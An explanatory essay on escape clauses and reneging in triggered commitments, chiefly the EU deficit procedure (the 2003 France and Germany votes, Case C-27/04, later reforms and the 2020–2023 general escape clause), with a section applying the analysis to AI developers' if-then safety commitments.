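# Escape clauses and reneging when treaty and fiscal triggers fire, and what they mean for AI commitments

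## What triggers and escape clauses are, and what counts as reneging

Some promises bind only if something happens. An insurer pays if the house burns down, and a state in an alliance fights if someone attacks its ally. Governments make such promises about budgets, tariffs, weapons and sanctions, and since 2023 companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have made them about dangerous models. Governments and companies give up little when they sign. Whether they will keep the promise becomes clear only when the condition is met, and by then different people may be responsible for keeping it.

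Under the budget rules of the European Union (EU), for example, member states promise to avoid excessive deficits, with a ceiling of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Article 104 of the EC Treaty, at issue in the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Commission v Council* (2004), set out the excessive deficit procedure, the steps that followed if a state exceeded the ceiling. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitored the figures, but the condition was met only when the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, declared the deficit excessive. A deficit of 3.5% therefore created no deadline until the ministers had voted. After that vote, the state had a duty to bring its deficit down within a set period. If it persisted in doing nothing, the Council could give it formal notice and, later, fine it.

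The example also has a default outcome, which is what happens if nobody takes a decision after the trigger fires. Here the procedure stayed where it was, because each further step needed a new vote with the approval of two thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the state concerned. Some agreements reverse this default with a snapback, under which lifted sanctions return automatically unless a new decision prevents it. The example also includes ways out. The procedure paused for a state that was complying, and it ended once the Council found the deficit corrected.

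### Escape, withdrawal, suspension and reneging

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that brings a duty into force when it occurs. This duty is called the triggered obligation. An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend a duty, on stated grounds, while staying in the agreement. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer stresses in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that a party using such a clause neither leaves the treaty nor violates it.

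A withdrawal clause lets a party leave a treaty altogether, usually after a notice period during which it is still bound. Most withdrawal clauses don't require the party to give reasons, whereas a party using an escape clause has to name a ground, and the others expect it to resume its duties later. International law also has rules for withdrawing from treaties that have no withdrawal clause.

Suspension means that a duty or procedure stops operating for a time but does not end. It can result from one party invoking an escape clause, from all the parties agreeing to a pause, or simply from a lack of votes to continue.

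Reneging is failing to perform a triggered obligation without a ground the agreement allows. A loophole is an escape clause that a party can use with little or no penalty even when the clause's stated grounds are absent. A government deciding whether to trust a partner needs to know whether the partner stopped performing for a reason both had accepted beforehand. Helfer notes that some scholars treat noncompliance itself as another kind of flexibility, a safety valve in a system with no strong enforcer. That may be a fair description of the system as a whole, but it doesn't help a government much with that decision.

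Much the same kind of clause can work as an escape in one country and as a loophole in another, depending on whether its use has a stated scope and end and whether somebody at home has the power to check both. Many human rights treaties, for example, let a government suspend certain rights in a national emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Helfer reports a study of derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007, which found that the governments most likely to derogate were stable democracies with strong courts and voters able to punish them. These governments generally told the other parties which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak, governments that derogated generally gave no such information and kept the derogation going for years. A second study found that autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, including violations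 of rights that the treaties do not allow governments to suspend, but found no such rise in democracies.

### A lawful vote not to enforce

Suppose the Commission asks the Council to find that a member state has done nothing about its deficit. A minister from another state privately agrees but votes no, and the procedure stops because too few others vote yes. Has the minister's government reneged?

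The Council has not used an escape clause, because it named no ground for one, and it has not withdrawn from anything. Whether it has reneged depends on whether it was obliged to vote yes. The wording of Article 104 suggests that it was not. Member states have a duty, because they "shall" avoid excessive deficits, while the Council has a power, because it "may" give notice to a state that persists.

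The Council held votes of this sort on France and Germany on 25 November 2003, and the Commission sued it. The Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a vote short of the required majority produces no decision, so there was nothing to annul. No rule of EU law turned an expired deadline into an implied decision, and the Council kept its power to act later. The procedure could stall in practice for lack of a majority without anyone having broken the law.

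The ministers also adopted written conclusions that day, agreeing to pause both procedures for as long as the two states kept to certain new commitments. The conclusions also postponed the deadline for getting under 3%. The Court did annul these conclusions, because the rules allowed a pause only for a state that was complying with what the Council had already told it to do, and the conclusions made the pause depend on the states' own commitments instead. The Court's press summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), adds that the Council had changed its recommendations without a new initiative from the Commission and had used the voting rules for a different step.

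The law thus treated failing to act differently from changing the terms. The difference mattered little to anyone concerned mainly with the deficits, since the procedure put no new pressure on the two states in either case. The judges also declined to say whether anyone could compel the Council to act against a state that kept ignoring its recommendations, and the value of the whole promise depends on the answer.

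France and Germany had to cut their deficits, and the Council had to press them to do so. These two obligations need to be judged separately. When the Council stalls, a country can fail to meet its obligation without any official finding that it failed. The Commission thought that France had taken no effective action, but the Council never established this.

### Five outcomes

A triggered obligation can end in five ways. The deficit rule can illustrate them all.

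| Outcome | What happens | In the deficit example |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | The party does what it promised, in time | The state brings its deficit down by the deadline |
| Escaped on valid grounds | The party sets the duty aside under a clause whose stated grounds are present | A severe downturn comes, and the state uses a clause written for downturns |
| Stalled | The duty never takes hold, or goes no further, because the responsible body takes no decision | The ministers vote and fall short of two thirds |
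| Rewritten | Someone changes the trigger or the duty, before or after the trigger fires | The ministers move the deadline back |
| Breached | The party fails to perform and has no ground that the agreement allows | The deadline passes, the deficit stays, and no permitted ground applies |

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one row. A party that invokes an escape clause without the required grounds has breached the agreement, however the act is officially recorded, because the clause allows escape only when those grounds exist. If the trigger condition has clearly been met but the responsible body never declares it, the obligation has stalled, as it does after a failed vote. Withdrawing after the trigger has fired counts as an escape if the party keeps performing through its notice period, though unlike parties that use other escapes, it never has to return. A party that stops performing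 on the day it gives notice has breached.

Rewriting is the hardest to judge because outsiders may be unable to tell whether the parties changed a rule because they learned it was a bad one or because it was about to bind them. Timing helps a little. A change is strong evidence of evasion if it comes after the trigger has fired and favors the party caught by it, but weak evidence if it comes years before anyone is near the threshold. Whether the change is legal is a separate question. The 2003 conclusions were annulled because the ministers had no right to rewrite the terms in the way they did.

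### Why parties bind themselves, and why they want a way out

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) gave the classic account of why a promise decays. They found that a well-meaning government that always picks the best policy for its current situation does worse than one tied to a rule, even when it fully knows the effects of its actions. In one of their examples, everyone would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once houses are there, though, the government's best choice is to build costly dams and levees to protect them. People foresee this, so they build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the dams. A promise never to build dams would have kept the houses away if people had believed it.

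The argument fits in two lines of algebra. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two successive periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's choices in those periods, and S the welfare that results. The public's first choice depends on both policies, x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), because people look ahead. Its second depends also on the first choice, x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period and then does its best takes x₁ as given, and sets π₂ so that

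∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made at the outset satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The extra term is the effect that the later policy has on earlier behavior, through what people expect. By the second period that behavior is in the past, so the government no longer counts the effect, and the original plan no longer looks best. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the government ends up with a worse outcome even though it weighs the whole future correctly at every step, so shortsightedness is not the cause.

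Triggered obligations work this way. The threat of a fine is useful before a deficit occurs, because it discourages governments from running one. Once a government runs a deficit anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out means that ministers who may need leniency themselves next year must vote to fine a government that is already short of money. The main reason left to impose the fine is its effect on what other governments will expect next time, which benefits later ministers.

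The political scientist Kent Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argued that governments tie policy to a number partly to reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame. When a cut follows from a formula, no one is obviously responsible for it. Weaver also warned that people start to fight over the statistic and that policy becomes harmfully rigid.

Governments want escape clauses because they may sign a treaty in good faith and then face a war, a recession or a revolt at home that nobody foresaw. Helfer compares these clauses to insurance policies. They make states more willing to join and to accept deeper commitments. But an escape clause excuses a party just when the others most need it to comply. If the clause is too easy to use, governments will use it whenever compliance is inconvenient. If it is too hard, some will refuse to sign, and others will sign and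 then violate the treaty. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled a middle course in which each use of the clause carries a penalty agreed beforehand.

The gold standard shows that a promise with an escape clause can hold for decades. Governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. *Monetary Policy Regimes, the Gold Standard, and the Great Depression* (Michael Bordo, 1999) describes an exception that everybody understood. In a war, a government could suspend the exchange and print money to pay for the fighting, but it was expected to return to the old gold price afterwards, even if that meant pushing prices down at home. Britain, France and the United States kept to this pattern in the classical period, from 1880 to 1914. Many countries in Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe instead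 suspended the exchange often and devalued.

Bordo and Hugh Rockoff compared the interest that these poorer countries paid in London on bonds denominated in gold. Those that had never suspended paid the smallest risk premium, and those that had never joined the gold standard paid the largest. In between, countries that had suspended and come back at the old price paid less than countries that had suspended and devalued. Lenders therefore charged countries something for using the escape clause, but more for breaking the promise. Some of the gap between those two groups probably has another cause, since a country able to return at the old price was likely to be in better financial health anyway.

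Theory supports this. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck distinguish excusable default, which happens in times lenders can recognize as bad, from repudiation, which has no excuse. In their model, a state that values its reputation sometimes defaults excusably but never repudiates, because losing lenders' trust would hurt it more than escaping the debt would help. This result depends on lenders being able to see the bad times for themselves, as a lender in London can see a war abroad. If only the debtor could verify the excuse, lenders could not tell the two kinds of default apart.

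### If-then commitments in AI

AI developers began making triggered promises in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, described these promises for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 as "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. The capability that triggers the commitment is called the capability threshold, which Karnofsky called a tripwire.

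Karnofsky's example was a model whose coaching would give a person without deep expertise, but with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer could offer such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only if terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

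One attraction Karnofsky listed was that people who expected such a model soon and people who thought it would never come could both agree to the commitment, since the doubters would expect to do little beyond some testing. This is the early stage of time inconsistency, when a promise is easy to make because some signatories think it will never bind them.

Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments might include an escape clause allowing a company to stop adhering if a developer outside the commitments came close to building more capable models. This clause is looser than the gold standard's wartime exception. It gives a reason for leaving but, in Karnofsky's short description, sets no date or condition for returning and lets the company judge for itself how close its rival is.

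The first results are mixed. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described its safety policy as built on if-then commitments. It reported that it had switched on the stricter safeguards of its third safety level in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not tell from its tests whether its models had passed the threshold. In February 2026 it restructured the policy, rewriting the later obligations before they fell due. It thought that one company might be unable to provide the protections for the higher levels alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organization that studies AI governance, argues that the old design gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so would have required very burdensome measures or even a pause. In the EU's procedure, by contrast, the Council as a whole decided whether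 a state's deficit was excessive, and the state concerned had no vote on the later steps.

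## The deficit procedures against France and Germany in 2003

The EU's deficit rules had their first serious test in 2003, when Germany and France, the two largest economies in the euro area, were both over the deficit limit of 3% of GDP. A protocol to the treaty set that limit and another of 60% of GDP for total debt. In 1997 the member states, largely at Germany's urging, added the Stability and Growth Pact, which consisted of a resolution and two regulations meant to make the deficit procedure quick and predictable. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, explain that the pact arose from a worry that markets do less to discipline a government's overspending once it shares a currency, and that the other members may have to bear part of the cost.

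### From a deficit to a fine

The Commission first wrote a report on the state's finances, and a committee of officials had two weeks to give its opinion. The Council of ministers then voted at up to five stages, each time on a recommendation from the Commission.

| Step in Article 104 | What the Council does | Time limit | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding (paragraph 6) | Decides whether the deficit is excessive | Three months from the date for reporting the figures | All member states |
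| Recommendation (7) | Tells the state what to correct and by when | Together with the finding; the state then has at most four months to act | All except the state concerned |
| No effective action (8) | Establishes that the state has not acted, and may publish its recommendation | At once when the state's deadline passes | All except the state concerned |
| Notice (9) | Orders specific measures by a set date | One month after the previous step | Euro states except the one concerned |
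| Sanctions (11) | Imposes one or more penalties | Two months after the notice | Euro states except the one concerned |

The whole sequence was supposed to take ten months. The possible penalties were extra disclosure before a state could issue bonds, a review of its loans from the European Investment Bank, a deposit that earned no interest, and a fine. The Council normally had to start with the deposit, which became a fine if the deficit remained two years later. So even without delays, a government would usually not have lost the money for good until almost three years after it reported the deficit.

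The texts also differed on how much choice the ministers had. The treaty allowed the Council to impose sanctions ("may"), but the regulation required it to ("shall") once the conditions were met. In the resolution, the heads of government invited the Council always to impose them, and to explain its decision in writing and publish the votes whenever it did not follow the Commission. The treaty ranks above the other two texts, and the Council later relied on that.

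### How the two cases reached the ministers

The European Commission opened the procedure against Germany first, on 19 November 2002, after forecasting a German deficit of 3.8% of GDP for that year (European Commission, 2003). On 21 January 2003 the Council found the deficit excessive and gave Germany until 21 May to adopt savings worth 1% of GDP. In May the Commission judged that the announced measures met this demand, and the procedure paused.

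The Council made the same finding about France on 3 June. It told France to act by 3 October and to end the excessive deficit by 2004. It also asked France to cut its structural deficit, which is the deficit adjusted for the business cycle, by 0.5% of GDP. According to Agence Europe's *France to improve budgetary situation as of 2003* (2003), the Netherlands and Denmark voted against this text. A report on vLex describes a declaration that the Dutch finance minister, Gerrit Zalm, added to the minutes. Zalm pointed out that the euro-area ministers had already agreed that countries with excessive deficits should cut by more than 0.5%.

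After France's deadline passed, the Commission asked the Council on 8 October to establish that France had taken no effective action. On 21 October it also asked for a notice requiring France to cut its structural deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004 and end the excessive deficit by 2005. The euro-area ministers put off the decision on 3 November, partly because the French finance minister, Francis Mer, had promised further cuts. Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003) reported that only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed the delay. On 18 November the Commission concluded that Germany's measures had proved inadequate and asked for a notice there too, with a cut of 0.8% in 2004 and the same 2005 deadline.

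Both proposals gave the state an extra year, so the Commission was already relaxing the timetable. The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* recalls that the bank thought these recommendations took the rules to their limit. According to American diplomats in Frankfurt, whose cable appears as Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, the Commission hoped that smaller countries, which disliked the extra year, would accept it in exchange for the notice, which moved France and Germany to the last step before sanctions.

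Germany refused any text based on Article 104(9), the paragraph on notices, even a draft assuring it that sanctions would not follow automatically if it was doing its best. The finance minister, Hans Eichel, was fighting the opposition and parts of his own party over the budget and did not want to look punished after making unpopular cuts. The diplomats thought France could seem flexible because Germany would block the notice anyway. Italy had defended the pact only weeks earlier but now sided with France and Germany. It expected its own deficit to be close to 3% in 2004.

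### The votes of 25 November

The ministers talked until 4:30 in the morning without reaching a compromise. They held formal votes only because the Commission insisted and a majority of states backed it. The Council of the EU's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), the official press release on the meeting, lists the states in favor of each text. Weighting their votes, from two for Luxembourg to ten for each of the four largest states, gives the following totals for France.

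| Text on France | States in favor | Weighted votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective action | Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Spain, Netherlands, Austria, Finland, Sweden | 37 of 77 | 52 |
| Notice | Belgium, Greece, Spain, Netherlands, Austria, Finland | 30 of 60 | 40 |
| The Council's own conclusions | Belgium, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal | 40 of 60 | 40 |

Eight of the fourteen governments entitled to vote agreed with the Commission that France had not acted, but they held less than half of the weighted votes. The totals on Germany were the same, with France voting in Germany's place. A notice to France was even easier to block, because Germany and Italy needed only one more euro state, of any size, to join them. Britain had no vote on the notices because it did not use the euro, but Gordon Brown, its finance minister, confirmed in a written answer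 in Hansard (2003) that it had not supported the Commission on the earlier step.

The conclusions passed with exactly the votes they needed. The ministers adopted them under the voting rule for a notice, which excluded the three countries without the euro. Under the rule for a recommendation, which the Court later said they should have followed, the same supporters plus Britain would have had 50 of the 77 votes, two fewer than required. They would have needed Denmark or Sweden, and both had just voted with the Commission.

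The Council and the Commission differed little on substance. The Council's text kept 2005 as the final date, but for 2004 it asked France to cut its structural deficit by 0.8% of GDP instead of 1%, and Germany by 0.6% instead of 0.8%. The two institutions differed more on procedure. The conclusions put both procedures "in abeyance", with the Council "ready" to give notice if the two states broke their commitments. This suspended France's ten-month deadline, which was due to expire at the end of December. A Council official told American diplomats that the Council's wording preserved the threat of sanctions, according to a second cable, Scoop's *ECB on the Stability and Growth Pact*. The diplomats doubted whether the Commission, having lost once, would ask for a notice again.

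### Case C-27/04

The Commission went to court on 27 January 2004. On 13 July the Court of Justice of the European Communities let the failed votes stand but annulled the key parts of the ministers' conclusions, and its reasoning shows how much freedom the ministers kept.

The Commission argued that the failed votes were still decisions, because a vote always produces one, positive or negative. By refusing to find that France and Germany had failed to act, it said, the Council had implicitly decided that they had acted. The Commission relied on *Eurocoton*, an earlier case in which the Court had allowed a challenge after the Council failed to adopt duties on dumped imports. The Council replied that its power to act in a dumping case ends when the time limit runs out, so doing nothing settles the matter, whereas the deficit procedure stayed open and the ministers could vote again the next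 month.

The Court agreed that the Council kept its power to act after missing a deadline. It reasoned that the deadlines were meant to speed up the procedure, and that if the Council lost its power by missing one, the whole procedure might have to start again. This reading prevented a state from permanently escaping the procedure by waiting for a deadline to pass, but it also meant that the ministers faced no legal consequence for missing one. Nor had the pause been necessary to keep sanctions available, since the Council could still have imposed them after the ten months without it.

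Before ruling on whether the Council's conclusions were lawful, the Court had to decide whether they were a legal act. The Council argued that they were a political text that only recorded a stalemate. The Court held that they had legal effects because they changed both the deadline for France and Germany and the standard for judging the two states.

The judges then accepted much of the Council's argument about its freedom. Ministers could read the economic data differently from the Commission and change the measures and timetable it recommended, provided they had the required majority. But they could not invent a different procedure, as they had done in adopting the conclusions.

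Under the judgment, the ministers could thus have lawfully asked for the cuts they wanted by giving France notice to cut by 0.8% and Germany by 0.6%. They chose not to because a notice would have put the two states one step from sanctions. This suggests that the ministers cared less about the size of the cuts than about the possible penalty.

### Why a failed vote remained the way out

Ministers who wanted to protect a colleague learned from the case to withhold their votes and write nothing down.

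The Commission can normally sue a state that breaks EU law, but Article 104(10) barred it from suing over the duty to avoid an excessive deficit or over the steps up to and including the notice. That left an action against the Council under Article 232 of the treaty for failure to act. The Court mentioned this route without saying whether it would succeed. The Commission would have had to formally call on the Council to act, then show that the Council had a duty to do so. The Council could have answered that the treaty used the word "may", and that it had in any case acted by holding a vote. Dutzler and Hable considered the prospects of such a case uncertain but found it hard to understand why the Commission had not at least tried it as an alternative.

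After the judgment, ministers could no longer soften a recommendation without the Commission's agreement, so any formal relief for a government had to begin with a Commission proposal. But the Commission still could not force ministers to enforce the existing terms. France and Germany needed only enough support from other governments to keep the vote for the notice below two thirds.

With the conclusions annulled, the old recommendations applied again, including France's 2004 deadline, which by then was almost impossible to meet. In December 2004 the Commission decided to treat 2005 as the deadline and recommended no further steps for the time being. France reported a deficit just under 3% for 2005. Germany missed the deadline, and in March 2006 the Council gave it notice to correct its deficit by 2007, a step the Council had refused to take in 2003. Germany's economy was recovering by then,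 and its deficit fell below 3% in 2006.

### The case for the ministers

The ministers had a real economic argument. Between spring and autumn 2003, the Commission had cut its growth forecasts for France from 1.1% to 0.1% for 2003 and from 2.3% to 1.7% for 2004. Its forecasts for Germany had fallen from 0.4% to zero for 2003 and from 2.0% to 1.6% for 2004. Tax revenue falls when growth does, and large spending cuts can make stagnation worse. The Commission accepted this, which is why it had offered the extra year.

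Germany could also argue that it had done what the Council asked. Its officials told the American diplomats that the structural deficit had grown since May because of revised statistics, lower inflation and a lower estimate of the economy's potential, and that budget policy had not changed. They resented having their case tied to that of France, which they thought had treated the procedure with disdain. When a rule sets a limit on a number that a government only partly controls, the government will sometimes exceed the limit even though it has done what it promised.

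Others blamed the 3% limit. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the pact "stupid" in October 2002 because it was so rigid (Davies 2003). In summer 2003, President Jacques Chirac of France asked for a more political reading of the pact. A fixed ceiling constrains governments most when their economies are weak and little when they are strong. A government that saves nothing in good years will hit the ceiling in the first slowdown.

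The Commission replied that even a bad rule has to be changed properly. "We cannot have rules à la carte," it said the day after the vote. The pact already had an exception for severe downturns, normally a fall in GDP of at least 2% over a year. The French and German economies had only stopped growing, which was far short of that threshold. Germany's deficit had also been well above 3% in 2002, before the 2003 forecasts proved wrong.

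Weak growth justified a later deadline, which both sides had agreed on, but it does not explain why the ministers refused the notice, since the notice contained that same deadline. Germany had met the terms set in January, so it had a better reason than France to object to the finding that preceded the notice. But the Council's text treated the two states almost identically. Both faced the prospect of sanctions, and they had enough votes to avoid them.

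Even some of the smaller states that had opposed the Commission admitted that their decision might have set a dangerous precedent, RFE/RL (2003) reported. Theo Waigel, the former German finance minister, was "outraged" that a country that had done so much to create the pact was disregarding it. The European Central Bank warned of "serious dangers" to confidence in public finances, though financial markets barely reacted.

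### The repairs of 2005 and 2011

The member states rewrote the pact in 2005. They extended the ten months to sixteen and gave a state six months instead of four to act on a recommendation. They also loosened the definition of a severe downturn, so that any year of negative growth, or a long spell of very slow growth, could qualify. If a state had taken effective action and unexpected events had then damaged its budget, the Council could now issue a revised recommendation with a later deadline, but only if the Commission proposed it.

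This was close to what the ministers had tried to do for Germany in 2003, but with a stated ground and a role for the Commission. The change is hard to describe as only a repair or only an evasion. The old rule did not deal well with a government that followed its instructions and still missed the target because growth collapsed. But France and Germany were still under the procedure when they helped to rewrite it. The reform also did nothing to prevent another failed vote, because the treaty still required a majority for each step.

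After the euro-area debt crisis, the EU addressed that problem with Regulation 1173/2011, which introduced reverse majority voting for fines on euro states. Under the old system, a state escaped sanctions if too few ministers voted for them. Now, once the Council has found that a state took no effective action, the Commission recommends a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP, which takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days.

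In the 2003 vote on giving notice to France, the five governments that withheld their support had 30 of the 60 weighted votes, more than enough to block it. Under a reversed rule with the same two-thirds threshold, they would have needed 40 votes to stop the notice, and it would have gone through.

The reversal was limited because a regulation cannot override the treaty, which still required an ordinary majority to find that a state had taken no effective action. Without that finding, there could be no fine, and the reversed vote would not apply. In a separate treaty in 2012, the euro states promised to support the Commission's proposals in deficit cases unless a qualified majority of them was opposed. This promise about how they would vote depends on their willingness to keep it.

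### The sanction record to 2026

In 2016 the ministers applied the new system to Spain and Portugal. On 12 July they found that neither country had taken effective action on its deficit, a vote that had failed in 2003. The Commission then had to recommend a fine, but the regulation allowed it to recommend a smaller fine or none because of exceptional economic circumstances or at the state's reasoned request. Both governments made such a request, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The Council agreed in August and gave both countries new deadlines.

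Reverse voting had made it hard for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission now had to decide whether to propose one, and it chose not to, although it had fought for enforcement in 2003. Its reasons were much like those the ministers had given earlier, including the difficult economy and the efforts the two governments had already made. The cancellation can be considered legally valid because the regulation provided for it, but other governments could reasonably conclude that even a formal finding of failure would bring no penalty.

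The EU has fined euro states for other budget offenses. Under the same 2011 regulation, Spain paid about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their accounts. In 2012 the Council also voted to suspend €495 million of development funds for Hungary, which is outside the euro, over its deficit, but lifted the suspension before it took effect. As of late November 2026, no member state had paid a fine for the deficit itself, and the Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) confirms that such sanctions had never been imposed.

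Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, may become the first country to be fined. Its deficit for 2025 was 3.5% of GDP by the EU's count, but an allowance for defense spending kept it within the rules, as The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026) reported in June. The deficit forecast for 2026 was well beyond the allowance. The ministers opened a procedure in July, according to Bonini's *Bulgaria, il Consiglio UE avvia la procedura per deficit eccessivo* (2026). On 24 November the Commission announced that it would ask them to approve a fine, because Bulgaria had not taken effective action and its deficit was heading for 5% of GDP.

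The proposed fine could reach 0.02% of the previous year's GDP, according to 李 (2026) in *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. That is a tenth of the standard fine set in 2011. The Council can impose another fine every six months until it is satisfied that Bulgaria has acted. Ministers may find a small recurring fine easier to approve than a large one, but it gives a government less reason to change its budget.

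Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposal unfair because other countries in the procedure were also failing to reduce their deficits (The Sofia Globe, *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*, 2026). Ten states were in the procedure that month. The Commission paused eight of the cases, including those of France, Italy and Belgium (ACTMedia, *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case*, 2026). Only Bulgaria and Hungary faced tougher steps. The Commission considered that both had taken too little action (Ionescu, *Din cauza deficitului bugetar, Bulgaria riscă să bifeze o premieră negativă*, 2026).

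The pauses have a legal basis that the one in 2003 lacked. The Commission now looks mainly at how fast a government's spending grows. Belgium's spending was due to grow by 2.2% in 2026, below its ceiling of 2.5%. The 3.1% forecast for 2027 exceeded the ceiling, but the allowance for military spending covered the excess. A state can comply on this measure while its deficit gets worse. The Commission expected that, without policy changes, Belgium and France would have the largest deficits in the euro area by 2028, at 5.7% of GDP. Neither country had a 2027 budget in place, which B.T.'s *Frankrig og Belgien undgår igen EU-krav trods store underskud og gæld* (2026) gives as another reason for the pause.

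## The EU general escape clause and its replacement

In 2003 the Stability and Growth Pact had an exception for a single state in a severe downturn, but none for a slump across the whole EU. This became a problem in 2009, when euro-area output fell by more than 4% and deficits rose almost everywhere. The Council then ran deficit procedures against most member states at the same time. In 2011 the EU added a general escape clause, in the same reform package that introduced reverse voting on fines.

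The clause applied only if the euro area or the Union as a whole was in a severe economic downturn and the extra borrowing would not endanger the sustainability of public finances in the medium term. *Activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact* (European Commission, 2020) explains that states could then "temporarily" depart from their normal budget path, and that the Council could set a new timetable for a state already in the deficit procedure. The clause did not define "temporarily" or specify who would decide that the downturn was over.

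### Activation in March 2020

On 13 March 2020 the Commission estimated that the pandemic could shrink the EU economy by 1% that year. A week later it thought the fall could match that of 2009, and it asked the Council to agree that the conditions for using the general escape clause had been met. It had already promised to leave the direct cost of pandemic measures out of its assessments, under a separate provision for unusual events. The general clause also made room for wider stimulus.

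The finance ministers agreed in a joint statement on 23 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Video conference of economics and finance ministers, 23 March 2020* (2020). Agence Europe's *Conditions for activating general escape clause of Stability Pact are fulfilled* reports that they adopted the statement by consensus. In 2003 ministers had also written their own text to relax the rules, and the Court annulled it. This time the Commission had asked for the step, under a clause that existed for the purpose. But neither the Commission nor the ministers set an end date, so by default the clause stayed in force until somebody decided to end it.

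The Commission stressed that the clause "does not suspend the procedures" of the pact. States still reported their budgets and the Commission still assessed them. In April 2020 the Council opened a deficit procedure against Romania, whose deficit had passed the limit before the pandemic. But the Commission stopped giving most governments numerical targets, and it proposed no other deficit procedures while the clause was in force.

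### When the downturn ended

The table sets each decision beside euro-area output, using figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the Commission's forecasts.

| Date | Decision | Euro-area output |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Ministers agree to use the clause | Falls by about 6% over the year |
| March 2021 | Commission expects to keep the clause for 2022 and end it as of 2023 | Roughly 5% below its level at the end of 2019 |
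| End of 2021 | None | Back at its level at the end of 2019 |
| May 2022 | Commission proposes to keep the clause for 2023 as well | Forecast to grow by 2.7% in 2022 and 2.3% in 2023 |
| March 2023 | Commission confirms that the clause will end in December | More than 2% above its level at the end of 2019 |
| December 2023 | The clause ends | Grows by about 0.5% over the year |

The Commission explained how it would decide when to end the clause in *Commission presents updated approach to fiscal policy response to coronavirus pandemic* (2021). Its "key quantitative criterion" was whether output in the EU or the euro area had returned to its level at the end of 2019. This test was more generous than the clause itself, since a downturn normally ends when output starts growing again, well before it has made up the loss. Paolo Gentiloni, the economy commissioner, said that it was "better to err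 towards doing too much rather than too little". He wanted to avoid repeating the mistake of a decade earlier, when governments had withdrawn support too soon. The finance ministers backed the approach two weeks later, as Agence Europe's *Member States support Commission’s move to freeze EU fiscal rules* reported.

Even by this generous test, the clause's condition was no longer met by the end of 2021, two years before the clause ended. Keeping it for 2022 is fairly easy to defend, because governments wrote their 2022 budgets in autumn 2021, when the recovery was incomplete, and they needed to know the rules in advance. Extending it to 2023 is much harder to defend. The Commission proposed the extension because of the uncertainty that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, even though it forecast growth in both years.

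The Commission had also relied on a forecast in March 2020, before the figures showed a slump. That was reasonable, because a government that waits for statisticians to confirm a downturn loses months in which it could have acted. But in 2020 the Commission expected a severe downturn, whereas in 2022 it was only worried about the risk of one. If a risk is enough, the condition excludes very little, since there is nearly always some risk of a recession.

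### The Fiscal Board's criticism and the Commission's reply

In November 2021 the European Fiscal Board, an independent five-member panel that advises the Commission, called the activation of the clause justified but recommended limiting the political leeway over when to start, keep and end it, according to Agence Europe. In 2022 the board was not convinced that the extension was necessary, because the circumstances that had allowed the freeze no longer existed, Agence Europe reported.

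In its seventh annual report, the European Fiscal Board (2023) noted that euro-area output had grown by 3.5% in 2022. Its chair, Niels Thygesen, said that the Commission was "de facto suspending the EU rules" even though the grounds for using the clause had lapsed. The Board also thought that the leniency did harm. High inflation had brought governments more revenue than they expected, but their spending, excluding temporary measures, kept growing unsustainably fast. Much of the new help with energy bills went to households and firms regardless of need.

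In *Fiscal policy guidance for 2024* (2023), the Commission confirmed that the clause would end in December 2023, but said it would not propose any deficit procedures until spring 2024 because the outlook was so uncertain. It also thought the EU should not simply return to the old rules while negotiating new ones.

The old rules required a state with debt above 60% of GDP to cut the excess by about a twentieth each year, which few people thought realistic. Italy, whose debt was about 140%, would have had to cut it by roughly four percentage points of GDP every year. Enforcing the rule in 2023, months before its likely repeal, could have done real damage.

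But that is an argument for changing the rule, and a downturn was the only stated ground for using the clause. The Commission had rejected much the same argument from ministers in 2003. It could also have ended the general clause and helped individual states through the pact's other flexibility, which it had promised in 2021 to use in full for any country that had not recovered when the clause ended.

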